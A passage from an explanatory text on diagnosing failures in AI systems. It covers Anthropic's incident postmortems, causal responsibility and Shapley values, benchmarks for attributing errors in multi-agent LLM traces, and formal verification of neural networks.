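In these experiments, researchers could run the system as often as they liked and change one thing at a time. Anthropic could do neither in the late summer of 2025, when it was tracing three overlapping bugs in the software that serves Claude. Its report *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) describes the bugs in detail.

The first was a routing error. From August 5, about 0.8% of requests for the model Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs. On August 29, a routine change to the software that spreads requests across servers increased this share, which reached 16% in the worst hour, on August 31. Routing was also "sticky", so a user who had reached a wrong server was likely to return to it. Some people therefore got poor answers repeatedly while others noticed nothing.

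The second was a wrong setting that Anthropic introduced on August 25 on servers that use Google's TPU chips. It occasionally gave high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, such as Thai characters in an English answer or obvious syntax errors in code.

The third had a longer history:

1. Claude calculates the probability of each possible next token in 16-bit numbers. The compiler for the TPU chips could convert some of the steps to more precise 32-bit numbers. Two steps that should have agreed on the most probable token could then disagree, and the token sometimes dropped out of consideration.
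2. Engineers noticed this in December 2024, in cases where the temperature was zero, and added a workaround.
3. In August 2025 they traced the problem to the mismatch in precision and rewrote the code. They removed the workaround because they thought it was no longer needed.
4. Its removal exposed a different bug, in a fast operation that finds the most probable tokens approximately. The operation should make mistakes only near the bottom of the list. For certain batch sizes and model configurations, it returned completely wrong results. The workaround had been hiding this.

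This is much like correcting the car's detector. The engineers improved one part of the system, which made the answers worse because another part had come to depend on the old arrangement. Here the dependence was between pieces of ordinary code, so entanglement does not require two neural networks.

The compiler bug was also hard to observe because its behaviour changed depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on. The same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next.

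Complaints began in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish them from the usual variation in feedback and did not investigate until late that month. Its tests had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. Privacy controls limited the engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported. When complaints jumped on August 29, the engineers did not immediately connect the increase with a routine change made that day.

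The overlap between the faults also weakened the counterfactual test. Engineers undid the wrong TPU setting on September 2 but did not deploy a fix for the routing error until September 4. In between, the routing error could still give users poor answers, so an engineer who judged the TPU repair by the overall level of complaints might have wrongly concluded that it had failed.

Anthropic isolated the compiler bug with a short program that reproduced it. The program gave wrong results on TPUs and right ones on ordinary processors, and Anthropic sent it to the engineers who had developed the operation. Anthropic then switched to an exact version of the operation, which turned out to run efficiently enough. It says that users' specific examples and patterns across their reports helped it isolate the other two faults, but does not describe the decisive step. Anthropic never reproduced the compiler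 bug on Sonnet 4, though it reversed the change there as a precaution, so it is uncertain whether the bug affected that model's answers.

### Three product changes

Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had a similar problem in the spring of 2026. According to *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (April 2026), the company began investigating complaints in early March and quickly established that the service that runs the models was unaffected. Three changes to the product built on that service had caused the problem.

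On March 4, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning from high to medium, because the model sometimes reasoned for so long that the screen appeared frozen. In Anthropic's tests, the change made the model much faster and only slightly less capable, but users complained that it felt less intelligent. Anthropic first made the setting easier to see, but most people kept the default, and the company reversed the change on April 7. Finding this cause required no debugging, because the software did what its designers intended and users disagreed with the trade-off.

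On March 26, Anthropic released a change meant to save money when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. The software was supposed to delete Claude's old reasoning once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn. Claude therefore kept working with less and less record of why it had made its earlier choices, and users described it as forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic believes the same bug caused separate complaints about usage limits running out too fast, because the deletions prevented the system from reusing stored work.

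Two unrelated experiments made this bug hard to reproduce. One involved message queuing and ran only on Anthropic's internal servers. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's reasoning and unintentionally suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, so staff missed the bug even when they tested the public version. The faulty code had passed several human and automated reviews, as well as tests of individual components and the whole product. Engineers took more than a week to find and confirm the cause, which was an interaction between Claude Code, the programming interface and the model's reasoning feature.

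Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty change. Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had the code from all the relevant repositories, but Opus 4.6 missed it. Stronger models may therefore catch more faults of this kind, but the test was easier than the original task because Anthropic already knew which change to examine.

The third change, on April 16, added a line to the standing instructions that Claude Code gives the model, limiting the text between actions to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. During the investigation, engineers removed lines from the instructions one at a time and ran a broader set of tests. One test showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and Anthropic removed the line on April 20. The line was easy to understand and limited length as intended, but engineers could find its effect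 on programming only by experiment.

As in 2025, each fault affected different users at different times, so the combined effect looked like a general decline. Anthropic was writing about its own products, and no outside investigator has published a comparable account, but both accounts are unusually specific about what the company's tests missed.

### Accidents without a broken component

Safety engineers have long argued that a system can cause harm even when every component meets its specification. The best-known statement of this argument is in Nancy Leveson's *Engineering a Safer World*, which uses the loss of the Mars Polar Lander as an example. When the spacecraft's landing legs unfolded during the descent, they produced brief false signals, which was normal for such legs. The software's engineers had been told that signals from the legs would mean the craft had landed, so the software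 switched off the engines. The craft crashed, although the legs and the software had both met their requirements.

Leveson calls this a *component interaction accident*, as distinct from an accident in which a part breaks. She concludes that making components more reliable does not necessarily make a system safer, because safety is a property of the whole system. Kroll and colleagues apply the same idea to AI. They call safety emergent, meaning that it is simple to describe for a whole system but hard to describe component by component. Tests of a model's fairness or robustness measure one component of a product, so they cannot establish that the product is safe.

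For the same reason, a component's good record in one system is weak evidence that it will be safe in another. Kroll and colleagues recount that Boeing defended a new 737 MAX subsystem to regulators by citing its success in a military tanker. The MAX version differed in important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal crashes followed.

The argument is right about components, but such accidents can still have a fault that investigators can find. Investigators of the Mars Polar Lander found that the designers had not allowed for the signals from the legs. The fault was in the design of the whole system, and clear requirements for the parts helped to reveal it. Learned components make such faults harder to find. In the car with the corrected detector, the developers may never have decided whether the planner's job was to reproduce its training answers from the old detector's output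 or to act on the true distance. The planner meets the first specification but violates the second.

Anthropic's six faults only partly fit the argument. The lower reasoning setting and the word limit worked as intended but still made the product worse. The other four faults involved something plainly defective, such as a misdirected request or a deletion that happened too often. In those four, interactions between components mattered mainly because they hid the defect or changed how many people it affected.

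### Can good engineering keep faults traceable?

A sceptic might say that these failures call for better engineering rather than a new theory of failure. If engineers keep components separate, log what passes between them and release changes gradually, they should be able to trace most faults.

The first part of this advice is well supported. Kästner and colleagues observe that engineers have always divided systems imperfectly, and that this mostly works. They recommend limiting the ways in which components can affect each other, testing them together, and deciding in advance how to settle conflicts. For example, if several parts of a self-driving car produce different target speeds, the car can always use the lowest. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) make a similar case in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*. They argue that engineers can often loosen the links between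 a system's parts, and so disagree with the sociologist Charles Perrow, who held that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts are tightly linked and interact in unexpected ways. Air traffic control is safe partly because it divides the sky into sectors, limits how aircraft pass between them, and leaves enough space around each aircraft for controllers to correct mistakes.

Adding safeguards is less reliable than making components less dependent on each other. In 1966, a piece of zirconium that engineers had added to a Michigan reactor for extra safety broke off and blocked the coolant, melting part of the core. Anthropic's December 2024 workaround was a milder case of a protective addition that later caused trouble.

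Logging also helps, as *From Logs to Faults* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) shows for systems that search a collection of documents and give the relevant passages to a language model, which writes the answer. In 37% of 1,500 runs of five such systems, at least one stage was faulty, and more than a third of those runs still produced a correct answer. In one of the paper's examples, the search misses the passage that defines an abbreviation, but the model already knows the definition. The fault stays hidden until someone asks about something the model does not know. Of the 357 runs with wrong answers, 71% had a faulty stage before the one that wrote the answer.

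Their tool, RAGLog, looks for faulty stages using only the logs of calls between components. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.73. Two general coding agents given the same logs, Claude Code and Codex, scored 0.58 and 0.52. On faults that the researchers had planted, RAGLog scored 0.84, Claude Code 0.80 and Codex 0.82. RAGLog takes about five seconds and half a cent per run, so a company could check every request. Like the captioning experiment, it benefits from stages that exchange readable text. It reports which stages misbehaved but does not show which one caused a wrong answer, a question that formal methods for dividing causes try to settle.

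Anthropic's cases are a harder test of the sceptic's view, because the company already followed much of this advice. In 2025 it released changes to small groups first, and all three bugs still got through. Its tests were not sensitive enough, and a gradual release helps only if someone can detect the difference between the old and new versions.

Some invented numbers illustrate the difficulty. Suppose that 10% of normal answers fail a quality check, and 30% of misrouted ones do. When 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server, the overall failure rate is

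0.992 × 10% + 0.008 × 30% = 10.16%

In a sample of 10,000 requests, chance typically moves the overall failure rate by 0.3 percentage points, so nobody would notice the rise. When 16% of requests are misrouted, the rate is 13.2%, and the problem is obvious. But if the log records which kind of server handled each request, an engineer can examine the 80 misrouted requests separately while the problem is still small. About 24 of them fail instead of the expected 8, a difference that chance would almost never produce.

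A log can therefore reveal a rare fault long before the overall figures do, if it records the relevant detail and somebody thinks to compare requests by that detail. Anthropic's engineers did not at first connect the complaints with a change that seemed routine. After the 2025 faults, the company said it would run quality tests continuously on the live service, which might have caught the routing error. In 2026 it promised to release changes that could make the model less capable more gradually, and said more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. Using the public version addresses the problem of the internal experiment, but it would not have helped with the change to how Claude Code displayed reasoning, which hid the bug in that version too.

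On balance, the two cases support the sceptic's claim that such faults are traceable, but they also show that tracing can be slow. Anthropic eventually identified a cause for all six faults, which had been in service for between four days and more than a month. It could do this because it controlled nearly every component and could remove a change and observe the effect. It did not control the compiler, so although it could avoid the faulty operation, it had to work with another team to get it repaired.

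## Dividing a failure among several causes

Removing either of the two identical mislabelled images left the network's mistake unchanged, so neither counted as a cause under the counterfactual test. The same problem arises whenever a failure has more causes than were needed to produce it.

### Three detectors that all miss

Suppose a car has three pedestrian detectors, which use a camera, radar and lidar, and it brakes if at least two of them report a pedestrian. All three miss a woman in the road, and the car hits her. An engineer replays the recording with the camera detector's output corrected. Only one detector now reports the woman, so the car doesn't brake and still hits her. Correcting only the radar or only the lidar gives the same result. None of the three misses passes the counterfactual test, although together they fully explain the crash.

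Designers use a voting rule so that one detector's mistake cannot cause a crash. The same rule means that correcting one detector cannot prevent a crash when all three have failed. Chockler and Halpern's *Responsibility and Blame* describes the same problem in an election that a candidate wins 11–0. No voter alone could have changed the result, so we might call the cause "diffuse".

### Actual causation

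Halpern and another computer scientist, Judea Pearl, proposed a definition of *actual causation* (what caused one particular event) that covers such cases. An investigator first describes how the system works in *structural equations*. Let c, r and l equal 1 if the camera, radar or lidar detector reports the woman, and 0 if it misses her. Then

brake = 1 if c + r + l ≥ 2, and 0 otherwise

In the crash, c, r and l were all 0. The equation works in one direction only, like an assignment in a computer program. Changing c can change whether the car brakes, but a driver who presses the brake pedal does not change c.

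Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, a cause need not have been decisive as things stood. It is enough that it would have been decisive under some *contingency*, meaning a supposed change to other parts of the system. Slightly simplified, a cause has to meet three conditions:

1. The supposed cause and the failure both happened.
2. Under some contingency, the failure depends on the cause. With the contingency in place, the failure disappears if the investigator also removes the cause, and still occurs if she does not.
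3. The supposed cause has no superfluous parts.

To test whether the camera's miss was a cause of the crash, suppose that the radar had reported the woman. The car would still hit her if the camera missed her, because there would be only one report, but it would brake if the camera reported her too. The camera's miss is therefore a cause of the crash, and by the same reasoning so are the other two misses.

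The second condition also rules out contingencies that would prevent the failure by themselves. If the radar and lidar had both reported the woman, the brake would have engaged whatever the camera did, so that contingency can't show whether the camera was a cause.

The result depends on which equations the investigator writes. In another of Chockler and Halpern's examples, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock hits first and breaks it. Billy's rock would otherwise have broken it, so Suzy's throw fails the simple counterfactual test. Under the new definition her throw is a cause, because the bottle's breaking would have depended on it if Billy had not thrown. Billy's throw also counts as a cause if the equations cover only who threw, but not if they also cover whose rock hit the bottle.

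In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, Halpern (2014) says that one thing causes another only relative to a model, and that there may be no single right model. He considers this an advantage because people can then argue about which model describes the world better.

This choice could change the outcome of an investigation into the three detectors. Suppose all three had learned from images that one vendor labelled badly, and correct labels would have made all three report the woman. The labels pass even the simple counterfactual test if the engineer includes them in her equations, but she will never consider them if her equations start with the detectors.

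### Degree of responsibility and the Shapley value

Chockler and Halpern also measure how close each cause came to being decisive. They define its *degree of responsibility* as

1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make this cause decisive. A cause that was already decisive has k = 0 and responsibility 1, and anything that was not a cause has responsibility 0. The camera's miss becomes decisive after one other change, a correction to either the radar or the lidar, so k = 1 and its responsibility is 1/2. The same is true of the radar and lidar. In the 11–0 election, five other voters would have to switch before one vote became decisive, so each voter has responsibility 1/6. In a 6–5 election, each of the six winning voters has responsibility 1. According to Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, the measure broadly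 matches how people allocate responsibility.

The *Shapley value*, which the economist Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the gains from cooperation, gives a different answer. Imagine that engineers correct the detectors one at a time, in a random order, and give all the credit to the correction that makes the brake fire. The Shapley value of detector i is its average credit:

average over all orders of [v(S and i) − v(S)]

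where S is the set of detectors corrected before i, and v is 1 if correcting a set would prevent the crash and 0 if it would not. Three detectors can be arranged in six orders. In each order the second correction makes the brake fire, and each detector comes second in two of the six. Its Shapley value is therefore 2/6, or 1/3.

Here is how the two measures compare for this crash and two variations on it:

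| Situation | Responsibility | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|
| All three detectors miss | 1/2 each | 1/3 each |
| Two miss and one reports the woman | 1 for each miss | 1/2 for each miss |
| All three miss, and the brake needs the lidar and at least one other | 1/2 each | Lidar 2/3, camera 1/6, radar 1/6 |

The Shapley values in each row add up to 1 because they divide the prevention of one crash among the detectors. Each responsibility describes how far one detector is from being decisive, so the responsibilities have no fixed total.

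Responsibility is more useful to an engineer who wants to know what would have prevented the crash. In the second row, she can infer from a responsibility of 1 that either correction alone would have been enough, which she could not infer from a Shapley value of 1/2. The Shapley value is better suited to dividing a repair bill, because the shares have to add up to the whole bill.

The last row illustrates a criticism in *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) that degree of responsibility does not account for how many contingencies a cause has. Correcting the lidar would have prevented the failure if either of the other detectors had worked, but correcting the camera would have done so only if the lidar had worked. All three detectors have responsibility 1/2, but the Shapley value gives the lidar four times as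 much as either of the others.

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes a lot of work, because the engineer must know what would happen under every combination of corrections. There are eight combinations for three detectors and more than a million for 20 components.

Both measures also depend on how the investigator groups the parts. Suppose one company supplied both the radar and the lidar, and she treats correcting them as a single change. That change alone would have prevented the crash, so the company's responsibility and Shapley value are both 1, and the camera supplier's are both 0. The camera supplier's share of the bill falls from a third to nothing, even though the crash is the same.

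So far the calculations ignore what anyone knew. Chockler and Halpern define *degree of blame* as the responsibility that a person should have expected an action to carry, given what they knew beforehand. Suppose the camera's supplier knew that its detector would miss a person pushing a bicycle, but believed that the other two each had an independent 10% chance of missing her. There was then an 18% chance that exactly one of the others would miss, giving the camera responsibility 1, and a 1% chance that both would, giving it 1/2. The supplier's degree of blame is

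0.18 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.185

This is well below the camera's actual responsibility of 1/2, because the supplier had good reason to expect the other detectors to make up for its own. Chockler and Halpern add that what someone should have known may matter more in legal arguments than what they did know. Their definitions also leave out intentions and alternatives, which are needed for moral judgments, and courts have their own tests of causation.

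### Failures in teams of agents

The engineer could calculate these values because she knew the voting rule, but nobody can write an equation for how a language model will respond to a different message. This matters when several language-model agents share a task. One might plan the work, another search the web, and a third check the result. When the final answer is wrong, the developer usually has a trace of dozens of messages and must decide which one caused the failure.

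Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, created the Who&When benchmark to measure how well language models can identify which agent caused a failure, and at which step. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems, on questions that required searching the web, using files and reasoning in several steps. A program assembled 126 of the systems, each for one question, and their runs have at most ten steps. The other system, Magentic-One, is a team of five agents that people designed, and its 58 runs have up to 130 steps.

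The task is to find the *decisive error*. A mistake is decisive if replacing it with a correct action would turn the failure into a success, with the earlier steps unchanged and the later ones adjusted to fit. If a trace contains several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the answer:

t* = the smallest t for which Z(original run) = 1 and Z(run corrected at step t) = 0

where Z is 1 for a failure and 0 for a success. This is the simple counterfactual test with a rule for breaking ties. If three agents voted like the three detectors and all made mistakes, the trace would contain no decisive error.

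Taken literally, the definition also makes the first mistake in a trace decisive even if it was harmless. Zhang and colleagues say that the later actions are adjusted "to ensure correctness", and a run with no later mistakes would succeed whether or not that mistake was corrected. Re-running the real agents from the corrected step avoids this problem, but the agents choose their words partly at random, so a single success may be luck.

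Three experts spent a total of 84 hours labelling the traces. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed. When several agents had made mistakes, the experts had to pick the most severe mistake, which is not always the earliest.

Zhang and colleagues then asked GPT-4o to find the errors in three ways. It read the whole trace at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly chose which half of the trace contained the error. Reading the whole trace identified the right agent most often, 53.5% of the time, but identified the right step only about 9% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Reading step by step identified the right step most often, 14.2% of the time, but identified the right agent only about 32% of the time.

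The methods were more useful for finding patterns across many failures. All three correctly identified the web-browsing agent as the one that made decisive errors most often in Magentic-One.

### Which mistake counts

Suppose a research agent invents a date at step 3, and a checking agent approves it at step 5. Correcting either step would have prevented the failure. Under the Who&When definition, the decisive error is at step 3 because it came first.

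Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, use a different rule in their benchmark, TraceElephant: they look for the earliest point when failure became inevitable, given what each agent was supposed to do. The run was recoverable while a checker could still catch the invented date, so the decisive error is at step 5. A tool that picks step 3 is therefore right on one benchmark and wrong on the other. Each step has responsibility 1 by Chockler and Halpern's measure and a Shapley value of 1/2.

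Most work on this problem assumes one answer per failure. *StepFinder* (2026) accepts that several steps may qualify and chooses the earliest, citing Occam's razor. *ASCon* (2026) describes two main forms of the task, one of which is to name a single agent and a single step. Having a single answer makes scoring easier, but neither that nor Occam's razor is a reason to think that the earliest mistake contributed most.

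Some recent definitions allow for joint causes. When no single correction would prevent the failure, *DCFA* (2026) chooses the step whose correction would reduce it most. This works if failure comes in degrees. With the three detectors, correcting any one alone does not reduce the failure at all, so all three tie.

In *FALAT*, Rafi, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for the smallest set of steps whose correction would be enough to prevent the failure. For the detectors, this set contains two of the three, which is more informative, but any two would qualify. They focus on failures with one decisive step and acknowledge that their approach may not suit errors spread across many interacting steps.

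*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) calls the hardest case *diffuse causation*, where many individually reasonable actions together cause harm. It concludes that such harm can be attributed only to the participating agents as a group. That seems too strong if investigators can test combinations of changes. In the table's last row, for example, the lidar had a larger share of the failure than the other detectors. But investigators rarely know enough about real agents to calculate such shares.

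### Why suspicion falls on later steps

An early mistake often looks reasonable when an agent makes it, and its effects become obvious only later. Each agent builds on earlier steps, so after one mistake the others may do sensible work on a false assumption. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, call this *downstream contamination*. In one of their examples, from Who&When, an agent clicks the wrong link at step 12 and lands on an irrelevant page. The later steps are failed attempts to recover. A tool that scores each step separately will tend to pick one of these attempts as the cause, because they look worse than a single click.

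TraceElephant's results are consistent with this. Chen and colleagues' tool found the decisive step in Magentic-One's traces 8% of the time when that step was in the first third of the run, 19% in the middle third and 52% in the last. They suggest that early planning errors may remain hidden until a later action fails. The handbook *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that blaming the last visible error "confuses detection with cause".

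Early origins also appear to be common. In *EMBERS*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) examined 384 failed runs of systems that research questions on the web. They traced 65.6% of the failures to the first stage, where the system breaks the question into smaller ones, 24.2% to the search and 10.2% to the final reasoning. They counted the earliest error in each run, which favours early stages, but excluded errors that the system later corrected.

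Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues try to correct for contamination by passing suspicion back to earlier steps. Their tool, SOAP, runs a language model over the trace and gives each step a score for how unusual the model's internal values are. It then uses the model's attention, a measure of how much each part of a text draws on earlier parts, to estimate which steps depend on which. The new score is

new score = own score + γ × (weighted average score of later steps that depend on it)

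where γ sets how much suspicion moves back. Suppose the wrong click scores 3 and two failed recoveries score 3.5 and 4. If both recoveries depend only on the click and γ is 0.6, the click's new score is 3 + 0.6 × 3.75 = 5.25. The recoveries keep their old scores, so the click now ranks first.

This adjustment raised accuracy on Who&When's short traces from 39.2% to 47.6%. Choosing the earliest of the five most suspicious steps instead lowered accuracy to 21.2%, so the improvement did not come from a general preference for early steps. But on another collection of traces, the adjustment added less than half a percentage point.

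### Results in 2026

The rest of the improvement since 2025 comes from fuller records, better models and greater use of models' internal values.

TraceElephant tests whether fuller records help attribute failures. Who&When contains what each agent wrote, but not the full instructions and messages it received. Chen and colleagues estimate that this prevents reliable attribution in at least 21% of Who&When's cases. They recorded these inputs for 220 failures in three systems and made it possible to run the systems again. With full records, their tool identified the responsible agent in 65.9% of cases and the step in 30.3%. With outputs alone, the figures were 54% and 17%. Replay should provide the strongest kind of evidence, but using it to test possible causes raised accuracy on steps only slightly, to 33.3%. The tool was also given the correct final answer. Without that answer, accuracy on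 steps was 26.1%, or 27.6% with replay.

Rafi and colleagues' tool, FALAT, is designed to separate the source of an error from the steps that carry it forward. It works out how the agents should have approached the task before processing their intermediate steps, so that their mistaken reasoning does not bias the analysis. It then labels the links between suspicious steps, for example as a follow-up, a correction or a new error, and assesses whether fixing each remaining suspicious step would have produced the right answer. A language model makes all of these judgments, so FALAT predicts the effect of each fix without testing it.

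*ReCast* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead runs a language model over the trace, records the model's internal values at each step, and uses them to train a small network to rank the steps.

Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested whether models contain information about which step caused a failure even when they don't name that step. The clearest case was Qwen 7B, a small model that named the right step in at most 14.3% of short traces when asked. A probe of its internal values identified the step in 47.6%. Editing the model so that more of this information reached its output raised the accuracy of its own answers to 30.2%. Because the probe was trained on labelled traces, it may have learned some of the annotators' habits as well as information in the model. Zheng and colleagues also asked newer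 models directly, including Claude Opus 5.

These are the shares of decisive steps that each method identified exactly:

| Method | Who&When, short traces | Who&When, long traces | TraceElephant, Captain-Agent | TraceElephant, Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, step by step (Zhang and colleagues) | 15.3% | 8.8% | – | – |
| FALAT, best model for each set (Rafi and colleagues) | 46.0% | 29.1% | – | – |
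| Claude Opus 5, asked directly (Zheng and colleagues) | 50.8% | 35.7% | – | – |
| SOAP, using Qwen3.5-9B (Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues) | 47.6% | 34.5% | 35.7% | 23.2% |
| ReCast (Jin and colleagues) | 45.4% | 33.3% | 35.7% | 27.0% |
| Full records, replay and correct answer (Chen and colleagues) | – | – | 32.9% | 33.0% |

The differences among the 2026 methods are too small to rank them. The methods were tested on different parts of the benchmarks and given different information, and some test sets were tiny. Zheng and colleagues' percentages for long traces imply that they tested only 28 and that Opus 5 got ten of them right. Chance typically moves a score on that few traces by about 9 percentage points. Scores have risen by much more than that since 2025, but even the best methods miss most decisive errors in long traces.

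ReCast scored far higher on two other benchmarks, with 84.1% on AFTraj-2K and 91.4% on Who&When Pro, a much larger successor to Who&When. For those two, however, it was trained on other traces from the same benchmark, so the high scores are weak evidence of how it would do on unfamiliar failures. For Who&When and TraceElephant it was trained on a separate collection, which is closer to the situation of a developer with a new system.

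### Is there one root cause to find?

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Kim et al., 2026) argues that the low scores on Who&When reflect the benchmark more than the models. If a failure has several reasonable explanations, a benchmark that accepts only one will mark good answers as wrong.

To show how common this is, In and colleagues built MP-Bench from 289 traces. Three experts, each with at least five years' experience in AI, independently marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure and wrote down what the agent should have done instead. They were deliberately given no guidance on what a correct approach was. Pairs of experts disagreed about failure-inducing steps in up to about 60% of cases. Of the steps marked by at least one expert, all three marked 16.2%, two marked 27.8% and only one marked 56.1%. So when one expert marked a step, a given other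 expert had also marked it a little under half the time.

Some of the disagreements were about method. In one illustration, an analyst who thinks the agents should have searched the web first marks an early step as a mistake, while another accepts their decision to start by writing code. Choosing between the equivalent repairs to a single network also depended on somebody's standards.

MP-Bench therefore has no single right answer. It ranks steps by how many experts marked them, and compares this with a ranking from several runs of a language model. A score of 1 means the two rankings match perfectly, and placing the most widely marked steps near the top raises the score most. On the main version of this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long traces and 0.79 on short ones, compared with 0.13 and 0.31 for random rankings. Combining models from different companies gave slightly higher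 scores. In and colleagues conclude that models were already capable of the task, but the assumption of a single root cause had hidden this.

The evidence supports only part of that conclusion. MP-Bench changed the labels, the scoring and the models together, so we cannot tell which change mattered by comparing it with Who&When. Ambiguity also does not seem to be enough to explain the first results. If every trace had two equally good answers, a perfect investigator who chose between them at random would score 50%. A score of 14% would require about seven equally good answers per trace, which is implausible when most of the traces had ten steps or fewer.

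Later results are more direct evidence against the conclusion. Scores on Who&When have more than tripled since 2025, although its labels still name one step per failure, so much of the original problem must have come from weaker models and methods. On TraceElephant, which also accepts only one answer, adding the missing inputs raised step accuracy from 17% to 30%. Assuming a single cause does not always produce low scores either. GPT-5.6 Luna, reading step by step without special training, scored 19.0% on Who&When's long traces but 63.6% on Who&When Pro.

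The experts might also have agreed more if the question had been more precise. TraceElephant's annotators had a rule for choosing the decisive step. Before any discussion, their agreement on steps was 0.64, on a scale where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect. This figure is not directly comparable with MP-Bench's, but it suggests that a shared rule helps. Agreement does not make the rule correct, as the example of the invented date showed.

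The argument made by In and colleagues may matter more from now on. The best scores on Who&When's short traces are around 50%, and one MP-Bench expert shared another's judgment about as often. The tasks are different, but if experts disagree about as much on Who&When, some of the remaining errors may be reasonable answers that the benchmark does not accept.

A ranked list of suspected steps avoids some of this difficulty. On TraceElephant's Captain-Agent traces, ReCast ranked the labelled step first 35.7% of the time and in its top five 78.0% of the time. A developer who can re-run the system could correct those five steps one at a time, then in pairs if no single correction works.

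## Verification against a specification

In verification, an engineer tries to show, before anyone uses a system, that no input will make it violate its specification. Testing can find violations, but only a proof can rule them out for untested inputs. By contrast, a developer who re-runs a failed task with one step corrected is working backwards from a failure.

### Why nobody has specified "pedestrian"

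Some programs have a short specification. A sorting program is correct if its output contains the same items as its input, in sorted order. An engineer can state this condition precisely and prove that a given program meets it for every possible list.

No car can literally meet the requirement "detect every pedestrian", because a camera cannot see a person behind a lorry. So the engineer adds limits, such as "every person at least 50 pixels tall and at least half visible". She also has to decide whether to count people on posters, in wheelchairs, inside parked cars or, as in Tempe, pushing bicycles. She can simply choose rules for these cases, but she still has to define a person in terms of the network's input, a long list of numbers, and nobody knows how to do that.

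A complete specification for pedestrian detection is likely to be hard to write, because it would itself be a pedestrian detector. The question "is there a pedestrian here?" has a yes-or-no answer, so a rule precise enough to check every answer could also produce the answers. An engineer could pair any image with "yes" and see whether the pair satisfied the rule. A company that had such a rule would have little reason to train a network.

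A specification may exist when developers use a network because it is faster or smaller than the alternative. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe a network that predicts good settings for a power grid. Finding such settings is a hard optimisation problem, but the constraints on them are easy to state: the power at each point has to balance, and no line may carry more than its limit. Santhanam and colleagues conclude that traditional verification "simply will not work" for deep learning, because there is no description of what the system should do. Their conclusion is about right for recognising pedestrians but too broad for deep learning in general.

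Engineers can still prove partial properties without a full specification. The aerospace company Collins supplied the same competition with networks that estimate how much longer an aircraft part will last. Nobody can write a formula for the right estimate, but Collins could require that the network's estimate change only slightly when a few sensor readings are wrong, move in the expected direction as readings shift, and stay within a given range when the inputs stay within theirs.

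Another of the competition's benchmarks comes closer to "every pedestrian". One network draws a camera image of a vehicle at a chosen distance, with four more numbers controlling the surroundings, and another estimates the distance from the image. The verifier treats the two as a single network and checks whether the estimate stays near the chosen distance for every setting in a small range. An engineer could do the same with pedestrians. The proof would cover every pedestrian the first network can draw, but it would not prove that the network can draw a woman pushing a bicycle.

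### Local robustness

The partial property that researchers study most is *local robustness*, which means that small changes to an input do not change the network's answer. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, define it for an input x and a distance δ. The network is δ-locally robust at x if

label(x′) = label(x) for every x′ with ‖x′ − x‖∞ ≤ δ

The symbol ‖x′ − x‖∞ stands for the largest change in any single number of the input. For a photograph, each colour value may change by at most δ, and all of them may change at once.

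Even a tiny δ allows far more images than anyone could test, but a proof of local robustness covers all of them. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 3,072 colour values. If each may go up one step, down one step or stay the same, there are up to 3^3072 possible images, a number with more than 1,400 digits.

A proof of local robustness shows that a network gives the same label to every image near a given one, but not that the label is right. If the network labels a woman pushing a bicycle "bicycle", the proof guarantees that it mislabels every nearby image too. A network that answers "no pedestrian" for every image is perfectly robust, although it never detects a pedestrian.

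The proof also covers only changes up to the stated size, δ. If a woman in a dark coat in front of a bright wall moves one pixel to the left, the pixel values along the edge of her coat change from nearly black to nearly white. A person would hardly notice the difference, but it exceeds any small δ. Fog and darkness change the values even more. A proof about one photograph applies only to images close to that photograph, so 10,000 proofs cover 10,000 small regions and leave out the images between them.

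Requiring a network to keep the same label within δ of every possible image would force it to give all images the same label, because any image can be turned into any other in steps smaller than δ. Katz and colleagues propose a global requirement that instead limits how much the network's scores may change between nearby images, so the label can still change. Checking this requires two copies of the network side by side, and they managed it only for small networks.

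### A network small enough to check by hand

Suppose a network has one input x, between −1 and 1, and adds the outputs of two ReLU units, which turn negative inputs into zero:

f(x) = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x)

The specification is that the output lies between 0 and 1.

The quickest way to check this is to pass ranges through the network instead of single numbers:

1. x lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1.
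2. −x also lies between −1 and 1, so ReLU(−x) lies between 0 and 1.
3. The sum therefore lies between 0 and 2.

This is true but too weak to prove the specification. An output of 2 would require x to be 1 and −1 at the same time. The calculation did not rule this out because it treated the two units as if their inputs were independent. A property may still hold when such *interval bounds* fail to prove it.

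Splitting on the sign of x recovers what was lost:

- If x ≥ 0, the second unit outputs 0 and f(x) = x, which lies between 0 and 1.
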